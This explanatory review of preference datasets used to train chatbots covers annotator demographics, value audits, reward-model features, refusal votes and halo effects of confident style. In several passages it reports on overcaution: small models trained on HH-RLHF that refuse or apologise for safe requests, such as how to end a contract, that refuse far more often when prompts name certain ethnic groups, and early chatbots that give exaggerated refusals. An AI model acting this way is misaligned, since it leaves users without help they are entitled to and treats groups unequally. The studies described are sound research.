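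Pay also affected what the dataset contains. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes workers who reused a template, asking for an insulting term for X that starts with the letter Y and changing X and Y each time. Workers on Mechanical Turk were paid per task, so reusing a template was a quick way to earn more, and it is little evidence of what they thought was wrong. The researchers tagged about 3% of their red-teaming data by type of harm. Discrimination and injustice was the most common tag, followed by hate speech and offensive language, while child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common ones. These frequencies partly reflect which attacks were easy to think of and quick to type, so they are not a reliable ranking of what the workers found most serious.

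The workers were also a narrow group. Anthropic gave much of the red-teaming to a large pool of American Mechanical Turk workers outside its regular team. Of the 115 in that pool who answered a survey, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and one was Middle Eastern or North African.

### Which groups appear in which part

The helpful part makes up about 73% of the dataset, and its conversations cover different subjects from those in the harmless part. Chehbouni and colleagues found that words such as "oregano" and "squash" were typical of the helpful part, while slurs and words about crime were typical of the harmless part. The topics extracted by a program included cooking, history and holidays in the helpful part, and digital piracy, relationships and alcohol in the harmless part. The only topic the two parts shared was talking to a chatbot.

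They then searched the prompts for 50 words that describe people's identities. "Old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpful part, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" in the harmless part. This would make sense if people mention Muslims to a chatbot mainly when trying to make it say something bigoted.

Both replies answer the same prompt, so a word in the prompt can't change the score gap on its own. But a model can learn which kind of reply wins after that word. If most of the prompts that mention Muslims come from red-teaming, the winning reply after "Muslim" will often be an evasion or a failure to understand, and few prompts in the helpful part will show a useful answer winning. The model may then learn to avoid discussing Muslims, even though the workers may have been objecting only to insults.

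### What small models learned from it

To test this, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small open models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose older models without extensive safety training so that they could attribute any refusals to the new data. They trained each model on three versions of the dataset: the helpful part alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version that left out comparisons whose prompts contained any of the 50 identity words. Each model first learned to imitate the chosen responses and then went through direct preference optimisation.

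The researchers tested the resulting models on XSTest, a collection of 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. Each model answered every prompt 25 times. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

| Model and type of prompt | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Identity words filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, safe | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
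| GPT-2 large, unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, safe | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B, safe | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT 2.7B, unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

*Share of answers counted as refusals.*

The harm comparisons clearly taught the models something about danger, since all three refused unsafe prompts much more often than safe ones. The comparisons also reduced toxic language. GPT-2 large was given 25 attempts to continue each of a set of sentence openings that tend to provoke such language. It produced at least one toxic continuation for 54% of the openings after training on the helpful part of the dataset, and for 16% after training on the full dataset. The other two models improved less.

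But many of the "refusals" weren't moral refusals. When somebody asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset produced an apology, a statement that it didn't understand the question and a request to rephrase it. The version trained only on the helpful part at least produced an attempt at an answer. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 large after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues suspect that the models learned these responses from the failed replies among the winners. The first stage of training makes their explanation more plausible, because the model learns to imitate the winning reply even when it was only slightly less bad than the losing one.

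The demographic comparison inserted each of the 50 identity words in turn into 25 safe and 25 unsafe prompts from XSTest. GPT-2 large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the safe prompts about African American people and 88% of those about Hispanic people. It refused 30% when the word was "young" and 20% when it was "older". After training on the filtered data, the models refused less often for almost all the words.

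These differences are large, but the prompts were unusual. The safe ones asked about nonsensical forms of discrimination against real groups, so a refusal rate of 92% doesn't mean the model would refuse nine in ten ordinary questions about African American history. The filtering experiment also leaves the cause of the refusals uncertain. It removed 6,724 comparisons, about 4% of the data, and GPT-2 large then refused fewer prompts, both safe and unsafe. The model may have stopped associating certain groups with harm, or it may simply have seen fewer examples in which annotators preferred an evasive response. Removing the same number of harm comparisons that mentioned no group would help to distinguish these explanations.

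The experiment can show that this dataset is enough to produce over-refusal and unequal treatment in a model that had neither to begin with, but not how often current chatbots behave this way. A model of this size may rely on a single word such as "Hispanic" where a larger one would understand the sentence, and commercial developers use other data and further rounds of testing. Bai and colleagues, who trained models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), found that larger reward models handled both parts of the data together better and were less sensitive to the ratio between them. Size didn't remove the problem entirely. Many of Anthropic's early models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure.

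### Whether harmlessness has to cost helpfulness

Anthropic's explanation for those early models was that "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on a red-teaming prompt and is much easier to learn than being useful. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts.

They also found that a reward model trained mainly on one part of the data did much worse than chance on the other, because a full and willing answer tends to win in the helpful part and lose in the harmless part. The relationship between length and winning also reverses. Judging by the averages in the audit, the winning reply was longer than the losing one in the helpful part, at roughly 85 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 77, but shorter in the harmless part, at roughly 39 to 50.

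Many researchers have treated this conflict as inherent to safety. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers that cite Anthropic's and found that half mentioned the trade-off as a consequence of making a model safe. They argue that much of the conflict comes from oversimplified goals and poor data. They grant that some requests force a choice, since step-by-step instructions for a would-be murderer can't be both helpful and harmless. But refusing to explain how to end a contract makes a model less helpful without protecting anyone.

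The audit is more convincing about HH-RLHF. Anthropic's workers rarely had the chance to choose a reply that was both decent and useful, so we can't infer from their choices how often the two goals conflict. Anthropic later tried another method. *Constitutional AI* starts with models trained only on human judgements of helpfulness, then uses a language model's judgements to make them harmless.

### What the texts are about

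In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined the values in the same dataset. They compiled a list of seven values from articles in philosophy and the social study of science, and five researchers then assigned one value to each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. All five coded a trial set of 200 texts, and their agreement was high, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Information seeking, or asking for facts to use immediately, accounted for 36.96% of the texts. Wisdom and knowledge, which covers learning for its own sake, was second at 30.75%. Duty and accountability made up 9.52%, and justice and the rights of humans and animals came last at 3.12%. The researchers conclude that the data under-represent the values that matter for civic life, and they worry about models trained on the data being used to give advice in medicine or law enforcement.

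These figures are closer to a count of subject matter than a record of what annotators favoured, so they don't show that annotators preferred facts to justice, even though facts are far ahead. Obi and colleagues coded chosen and rejected texts together, so a response that a worker turned down could add to a value's share just as much as one that won. In one text, a user asks how to buy a slave and the chatbot replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" The researchers coded it under justice and rights. In another, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chatbot suggests calling them "Wombo". The researchers coded that text under civility and tolerance, although they describe it as unethical.

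The 3.12% may largely reflect how Anthropic divided its workers' time. The two information values make up 68% of the coded texts, close to the 73% of the dataset that comes from the helpfulness task. If Anthropic had collected twice as many red-teaming conversations, the share of moral subjects would presumably have risen even if the workers' views had stayed the same.

Obi and colleagues later trained a language model to apply their seven labels and ran it on the whole dataset, this time separating the chosen texts from the rejected ones. If workers had consistently favoured one value over another, the favoured value's share should have differed between the two sets. The model labelled 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones "wisdom and knowledge", and 1.76% of each set "justice and rights".

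The method could hardly have detected a preference for justice, so this result doesn't show that workers were indifferent to it. The two texts in a pair contain the same conversation and differ only in the last reply, so they are nearly always about the same subject. The labelling model also processed at most 128 tokens of each text, while the conversation before the last reply averages about 155 tokens by the audit's count. If the model started from the beginning, as such models usually do, it would often have stopped before the last reply.

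## Which features of a response predict the choice

Labelling conversations by subject explains little about why one reply was chosen over another. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead searched seven preference datasets for ways in which paired responses regularly differ, then estimated how well each difference predicted the choice. They didn't decide beforehand what to look for, so they could find preferences that nobody had thought to test, such as a strong tendency in one dataset to reject answers that mention the environment.

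### From two responses to a list of features

The method starts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Movva and colleagues computed an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each response and subtracted one from the other. The result captures how response A differs from response B, but a person can't read it.

To make the differences between paired responses readable, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild its input from a few features. It learned 32 features for each dataset and used about four, on average, to describe each pair. A feature is positive when response A has more of some quality, negative when response B has more, and zero when the two don't differ in it.

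At this stage the features have no names. For each feature, the researchers showed the language model GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature was strong and asked it to describe how the responses differed. To check the description, they had a smaller model read 300 other pairs and pick the response that fitted it better. They kept a feature only if these picks correlated with the feature's values, and about 20 of the 32 passed in a typical dataset.

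Finally, they ran a separate regression for each feature:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here *z* is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice when length is held constant. Without the length term, many of the strongest features are proxies for length.

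The researchers translate β into a change in win rate, which is the difference in percentage points between response A's chance of winning when A has the feature and its chance when B has it instead. In LMArena, this change is 19% for formatting with headings, lists and bold type, so the formatted response wins about 60% of the time, not 69%. A response with a feature whose effect is −31% wins about 34% of the time.

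### Which values a dataset can reveal

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the paired responses, so annotators' choices could reveal a preference about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response annotators chose. Developers can find the measurable preferences before paying for any labels, because the autoencoder needs only the responses.

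The differences annotators choose between depend heavily on where the responses come from, as PRISM and Community Alignment show. Both projects gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came independently from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. When asked about abortion, one model might give information and another might decline to discuss it. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, prompted to express diverse values, and differed in what they recommended: luxury or a tight budget, tradition or novelty, practical steps or a change of attitude.

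Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, tested whether models could learn particular values from PRISM's responses. They had a language model relabel PRISM's pairs, always choosing the response that better expressed one value, such as respect for tradition, and then trained models on the new labels. Even with such consistent labels, the trained models expressed the value more than their starting versions only about as often as chance would predict. When the researchers replaced PRISM's responses with ones from a single model asked to express diverse values, the trained models expressed the chosen value more than their starting versions in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. The same language model supplied the labels and graded the results, which may inflate the absolute figures, but it did so for both sets of responses. Making a model's word choices more random didn't reliably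 help, because random wording can still express the same values.

In Community Alignment, annotators chose among four responses at each turn. In the first turn, three came from the prompt for diverse values and the fourth was the model's ordinary answer. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions on a single question vary. Researchers can also estimate individual preferences, because the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

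### When irrelevance looks like a value

Prompting a model for diverse values may lead it to bring up a value where nobody wanted it. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers the win rate by 34%, one of the largest effects in the dataset. The examples suggest that responses brought up sustainability where annotators didn't want it. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

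Movva and colleagues conclude that annotators who rejected responses about sustainability mostly objected to their irrelevance. When one user wanted stylish outfits for a formal event, the winning response suggested a classic black tuxedo, while the losing one put sustainability first and recommended renting or going to a thrift shop. When a beginner wanted help building a website, the losing response began with the environmental impact of being online. Even a committed environmentalist could reject both losing responses for failing to help. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to mark down sustainability in general, even when a user asks how to cut their emissions.

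Irrelevance probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though. The effect varied considerably in strength between annotators, and it varied with their politics and country. If individual effects follow a bell curve, as the researchers' model assumes, about one annotator in ten would lean towards answers that mention sustainability. If the remarks were merely irrelevant, they should have bothered people of all political views about equally, unless people are quicker to call a remark irrelevant when they disagree with it. To separate irrelevance from disagreement, researchers would need prompts where sustainability is plainly relevant.

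Another feature has the same flaw of combining two properties. Responses that offer "cultural/spiritual reflections rather than concrete practical details" lose 25%, but we can't tell from this figure whether annotators disliked the spirituality or wanted the missing details.

### Sorting the features

Movva and colleagues didn't divide their features into taste, helpfulness and moral judgement, but many have an obvious home.

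| Feature | Dataset | Change in win rate | Likeliest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold type | LMArena | +19% | Taste |
| Narrative prose instead of lists | Community Alignment | −48% | Taste |
| Slang and informal language | Reddit | +7% | Taste |
| Concrete, practical suggestions | Community Alignment | +36% | Helpfulness |
| Direct advice instead of a clarifying question | HH-RLHF | +7% | Helpfulness |
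| Uncertainty or deflection instead of an answer | HH-RLHF | −14% | Helpfulness |
| Engaging with violent or illegal requests | HH-RLHF | −14% | Moral judgement |
| Fulfilling a harmful request | PKU-SafeRLHF | −34% | Moral judgement |
| Neutral tone without swearing | HH-RLHF | +14% | Taste or moral judgement |
| Declining to give opinions on controversial topics | PRISM | −14% | Any of the three |
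| Avoiding sexual or intimate roleplay | LMArena | −14% | Any of the three |
| Refusing the request | LMArena | −31% | Any of the three |

Formatting is the best candidate for pure taste. Annotators in Community Alignment varied more on prose versus lists than on any other feature, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs, against the majority. But a preference for one format can also be about usefulness. One annotator explained that a numbered list of stops made a cycling route easier to read and understand. The researchers suggest letting developers adapt layout, but not political content, to each user. In their test, learning an annotator's taste in layout from up to 16 conversations slightly improved predictions of that person's other choices.

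In the moral rows, the −14% for HH-RLHF partly measures whether Anthropic's red-teaming workers followed instructions, since they were told to name the more harmful reply. The effect is also small for such a direct question. The reply that engages with the violent or illegal request still wins about 43% of the time, perhaps partly because many of Anthropic's pairs offered no decent alternative.

PRISM's annotators disliked responses that declined to express a view on controversial topics, but also those that asserted definite opinions (−8%). They seem to have wanted a chatbot that would discuss abortion or religion without taking sides. Someone may reject an evasive answer because they find it useless, because it irritates them, or because they think it cowardly to dodge a serious question.

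### Datasets that pull in opposite directions

Each dataset's features come from its own autoencoder, so Movva and colleagues needed another way to compare datasets. They picked twelve fairly general features and had a language model judge which response showed more of each, in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Preferences in Reddit and LMArena often conflicted with those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. A flippant joke helps a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurts it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters like an informal tone, while PRISM's annotators dislike it more than any other feature on the list. Reddit users favor criticism and talk of harmful consequences, which Community Alignment's annotators dislike.

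This doesn't show that the groups have different values. In the Reddit data, the researchers counted a comment as preferred if it had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as its rival. Most people who upvote a joke under a request for advice didn't need the advice, and the person who asked might have voted differently.

Developers commonly combine several preference datasets before training, so one reward model learns from their contradictory preferences. If half the pairs reward jokes and half penalize them, a model that can't distinguish the settings they came from will learn to be nearly indifferent to jokes. If it can distinguish them, for instance because the prompts look different, it may learn to reward jokes with some users and not others, based on a distinction its developers didn't choose. Movva and colleagues raise the problem but didn't train a model on such a mixture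 to see which happens.

### What a vote against a refusal means

A refusal leaves the user without what they asked for, may sound cold or preachy, and often implies that the request was wrong. On LMArena, the voter has usually written the request, and a person who has just asked for an erotic story is unlikely to vote for the chatbot that declined to write it. However, dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain the votes on sexual content. When Movva and colleagues removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, responses that avoided sexual descriptions still lost just as heavily.

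Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used a small language model trained on hand-labelled examples to identify refusals in nearly 50,000 comparisons from the same website. According to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, ethical refusals cut a response's win rate from 36% to 8%. (The starting figure is presumably below half because voters can declare a tie.) Movva and colleagues found a smaller drop, perhaps because their feature also picks up vaguer kinds of non-compliance. Kireyev points out that Pasch's comparison makes no causal adjustment, which matters because requests that provoke refusals are unusual and the people who make them may be too.

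In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch separates two kinds of refusal. An ethical refusal cites safety or a norm, as in "I can't help with that because it may be harmful". A technical refusal cites a limitation, such as having no access to current data. Language models acting as judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than human users did, but there was no such gap for technical refusals. Both kinds deny the user an answer, so if the models had simply penalised missing help less than people did, they would have been more lenient towards both. The gap must therefore be related to the moral reason given or to the requests that prompt it. Developers who replace human annotators with a language model, as UltraFeedback's makers did, may change how much their data favour ethical refusals.

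People dislike refusals even when they have no moral content. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more satisfied with hallucinations (made-up answers) than with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, although participants still got no answer. Wording evidently matters to moral judgement as well as to satisfaction. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the way a chatbot responded predicted ratings of its ethical appropriateness far better than the user's intentions did.

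Kireyev measured whether users continued the conversation, rather than how they voted. Since generation involves chance, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing such conversations comes close to an experiment if the refused and answered prompts do not differ in other ways. Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of model and conversation log. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, although one estimate was positive, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users trying the same request again. Users who are annoyed by a refusal, and would vote against it, may therefore still continue the conversation.

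### Reversing the votes

Every pair has a value on every feature, so researchers can trace a preference back to particular votes and change them. Movva and colleagues did this with LMArena's votes against refusals. They took up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the labels so that the refusal won. They trained one small reward model on the original votes and others on the edited votes, then tested them all on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models.

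The model trained on the original votes had learned to prefer unsafe answers, and was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. After 1,000 swaps, its accuracy rose to 46.2%, while scores on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. This is good evidence that a small number of votes can cause much of the harm, and that a developer can undo part of it with little effort.

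But "right" here means safe by RewardBench 2's standard. The voters saw both responses and picked the other one. Movva and colleagues call such votes "misaligned" and overrule them. The edited dataset therefore reflects the researchers' view of when a chatbot should refuse, checked against the view of the benchmark's makers. In Coyne's terms, the relabelling treats voters as an extension of the designers.

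The strongest examples vary a good deal. One winning response was a story about a woman's sexual relationship with her dog, and few companies would want a chatbot to learn from that vote. Another was a mock interview with the sole survivor of a plane crash, who burps and hints that she has eaten the other passengers. The losing response was a refusal that cited "implied harmful acts". Many adults would find the interview tasteless rather than wrong, and the refusal silly. Swapping the preference labels in both cases, so that the losing response wins, teaches a model that the two requests deserve the same response.

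The swaps also rearranged LMArena's ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro. The ranking therefore depends quite heavily on whether one counts voters' dislike of refusals.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are correlations. Responses with headings and bold type might win on LMArena partly because the better chatbots use them. A reward model will learn the association either way, so the finding helps predict what training will do even where it is poor evidence of what people want.

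The features also leave out a lot. The researchers scored predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across five datasets, predictions from the features averaged 0.672 and those from a reward model averaged 0.766. The features achieved an average of 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, with the percentage calculated separately for each dataset before averaging. The figure was 93% in LMArena but only 30% in HH-RLHF, the dataset that matters most for moral judgement.

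Most of the drop in score on HH-RLHF occurs before the autoencoder step. The reward model scores 0.789, while a simple predictor that uses the full embeddings scores only 0.647. These embeddings represent the responses without the prompt, and adding information about how prompt and response fit together raises the score to 0.674. This makes sense for moral questions in particular, since instructions for opening a locked door are harmless if the user has lost their keys and harmful if they have just mentioned a neighbour's jewellery. A method that uses only the replies will miss some of what made one of them wrong to give. The researchers also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, so their results provide little evidence about how annotators weigh correctness.

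Annotators' explanations offer some evidence that the features reflect their reasons for choosing. For a sample of 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, a language model checked whether the annotator's written reason mentioned any of the features active in that pair. It did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when the model checked for inactive features instead. People often misreport their reasons, so a perfect match would have been surprising.

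*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that produces written rules instead. A language model reads each pair and the annotator's choice, then proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". A program merges near-duplicates, and the language model applies each remaining principle to the whole dataset. The principles that best reproduce the choices form a "constitution". To check that the model was following the rules rather than its own preferences, the researchers reversed all the labels in one dataset. The model agreed with 34% of the reversed choices in unseen pairs without a constitution and 61% with one.

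Findeis and colleagues concede that different constitutions may reproduce the same choices equally well, as different weights did in the vaping example. The rules in a constitution also tend to be broad. One that Movva and colleagues obtained from LMArena favours "creativity and clarity", which combines taste with usefulness, and none of the rules they obtained there captured the voters' preference for unsafe answers. They also compared the ten leading features from each method on five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 were statistically significant predictors of choices, compared with 28 from the older method, though the older method did at least as well on PKU-SafeRLHF.

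### From the choices to the reward model

A feature can predict people's choices without having much influence on the model trained on them. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) therefore analysed a reward model's scores instead of the human choices. They compared two versions of a small open reward model, one trained on HH-RLHF and other data, and one trained only on the other data. They used GPT-4 Turbo to mark each text in HH-RLHF for 19 features they had chosen in advance. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were "target features" that the training was supposed to instil. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler features" that a model might pick up by accident.

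Before training on HH-RLHF, the model scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, other features being equal. After training, it scored them 2.09 points higher. Eloquence raised the score by 1.40 points before training and by 0.81 points after. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the trained model would choose a harmless reply over an otherwise identical harmful one 89% of the time, and an eloquent reply over a clumsy one 69% of the time. Training shifted weight from eloquence, which is a matter of taste, to harmlessness, which is closer to a moral judgement, but eloquence still had a considerable effect.

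SEAL's division of features into targets and spoilers doesn't match the division between morality and taste. It counts refusal, sexually explicit content and breaches of privacy as spoilers, alongside eloquence. A worker who rejects a reply because it gives out someone's home address is making a moral judgement, but SEAL would class the result as something the model wasn't meant to learn.

The trained reward model still scored the worker's rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier version had agreed with the worker but the trained one did not. Revel and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous data. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the worker in 86% of the pairs where both versions did, but in only 34% of the pairs where neither did. Some of the labels in this second group are probably mistakes, or choices between two bad replies. But the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo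 may also share an idea of harmlessness that the workers didn't hold, in which case treating the disagreements as noise would discard the workers' moral judgement.

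## How style and flattery change judgements of truth, help and morality

An annotator's taste in style can outweigh their moral judgement or change it. In the vaping example, one annotator might disapprove of reading a child's private messages but still pick response A because its numbered list is so much easier to read. Another might stop disapproving because the advice is so calm and well organised that searching the child's phone begins to seem reasonable. The second case is an example of the halo effect, the tendency of one good quality to raise a judge's rating of unrelated qualities.

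Overall choices can't distinguish the two annotators. Say that each extra point of style makes a response look *c* points more acceptable than it would in plain prose. If Δ stands for the difference between the two responses in taste, helpfulness or moral acceptability, the gap in scores becomes

$$w_T\,\Delta T + w_H\,\Delta H + w_M(\Delta M + c\,\Delta T) = (w_T + c\,w_M)\,\Delta T + w_H\,\Delta H + w_M\,\Delta M$$

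Someone with a taste weight of 1, a moral weight of 1 and a halo of *c* = 0.5 therefore makes the same choices as someone with a taste weight of 1.5 and no halo. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the style, keep the substance the same, and ask only about morality. A person who likes numbered lists but has no halo will give both versions the same moral rating.

### Confident answers and factual errors

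The best evidence of a halo effect in ratings of chatbot responses concerns factual accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. Language models wrote most of the texts. A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

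To check whether annotators were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these responses as less relevant, but they also marked them as less accurate and more self-contradictory, although whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt. Annotators might have mistaken a true description of one thing for a false description of another, which could explain the extra factual errors but not the extra contradictions. The researchers suspect that annotators formed a poor first impression and then expected to find other faults.

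The researchers then deliberately varied the style by giving the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. They used other instructions to request simple or complex language. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 of the resulting texts, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300.

| Style the model was told to use | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
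|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

*Share of responses marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals.*

Crowdworkers found errors in authoritative responses less than a third as often as in cautious ones, whereas the researchers found errors in authoritative responses about twice as often as in cautious ones. The researchers' percentages are rough because 300 texts divided among five styles leaves about 60 for each. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The instructions changed more than the tone, since cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. But these problems mostly affect how many errors the responses really contained, and the researchers' count would have to be very wrong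 for the authoritative responses to be as accurate as crowdworkers thought.

It is less clear why the crowdworkers missed so much. A confident tone may have made false statements seem true, or it may have made people less likely to check them. Their instructions were to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they were paid £0.60 a pair, and their median wage of over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error. Xing's model of limited attention would fit this well. If so, more time or better pay might help, but neither would do much for someone who had looked up a claim and still trusted the confident response.

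Assertive responses also received higher overall ratings (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is the maximum). This could be because people reward confidence or because good answers sound confident. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

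None of this measures moral judgement directly. The researchers asked about harm at first, but dropped the question after finding it in fewer than 1% of responses. A factual error can still lead to a moral one. For example, an annotator who believes a confident but wrong statement about a drug dose has no reason to object to it as dangerous.

### LMArena's style control

The researchers behind LMArena wanted to know whether some chatbots ranked highly because they wrote long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their solution, which adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

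$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here β is the strength of each chatbot, *z* is the difference between the two responses in one feature of style, and γ is the influence of that feature on votes. The four features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two responses' values, so 20 extra tokens count for a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens but for almost nothing when they have 500 and 520. It then puts the features on a common scale.

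Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. If two chatbots were equally strong and their responses had the same formatting, a response one unit longer on that scale would win about 56% of the time. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore comes from longer answers containing more of them.

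Adjusting the ranking for style moved some chatbots many places. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

The adjusted ranking does not isolate substance. LMSYS points out that explaining each step in a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and better, and the regression may attribute some of that improvement to style. The method also can't identify a halo effect, in which voters choose long answers because they look better researched, since the length coefficient would also rise if voters simply enjoyed reading long answers.

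Researchers also have to decide what counts as style. LMSYS suggests that they could add "common words associated with refusal" to the list of style features, which would treat part of a chatbot's decision not to help as style.

Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later analysis from the same website, also adjusted for emojis and emotional tone. A language model sorted responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and was told to ignore the mood of the subject matter. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Adjusting for tone and style lowered the rank of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7. But the classifier's definition of "positive" included "supportive", and that of "very positive"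 included "highly encouraging". A response can be encouraging through style alone, by using exclamation marks, or through its content, by telling a user that their plan is good.

### Why people rate GPT's moral writing highly

In several experiments, people judged moral writing without knowing whether a person or a language model had written it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an action was or wasn't wrong. The actions ranged from hitting a pizza boy to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best of the answers the researchers had collected from 68 philosophy students.

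Participants compared ten pairs of passages, each with one by GPT-4 and one by a student. For each pair, they chose the better passage on ten qualities or said they had no preference. GPT-4 led by an average of 2.96 pairs out of ten for intelligence, 2.10 for agreement, 1.54 for trustworthiness and 1.17 for moral virtue, and neither side led on compassion. The lead for virtue is small, about one more preference for GPT-4 than for the student over ten pairs, but it was consistent enough across participants that it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Only seven people guessed that a machine had written some of the passages.

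This experiment concerns moral judgement much more directly than the one about factual errors. However, participants judged which writer seemed more virtuous and which passage they agreed with more, which is not quite the same as judging whether a chatbot would be right to give the response.

The passages also differed in wording and substance. In one scenario, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student's passage calls the victim "hard-working", which the scenario doesn't mention, and condemns the robber for feeding his addiction. GPT-4's passage refers to the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Both condemn the robbery, so the verdict doesn't explain why a reader would prefer GPT-4's version. The reader may like its formal language, or may think the violation of someone's rights is a better reason to condemn the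 robber.

Aharoni and colleagues limited some of the stylistic differences by correcting the grammar, removing phrases such as "In my opinion", and telling GPT-4 to keep its answers short. GPT-4's passages were still longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324. The researchers acknowledge that style and content are hard to separate because readers use word choice to work out what a passage means. They suggest matching the lengths more closely or presenting the moral responses as pictures. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to their experiment, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to style.

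Poor student writing can't be the whole explanation, because language models have also done well against a professional. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' ethical questions in a newspaper column. The comparison involved 900 participants and 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 501 adults also slightly preferred GPT-3.5's moral explanations to those of other participants.

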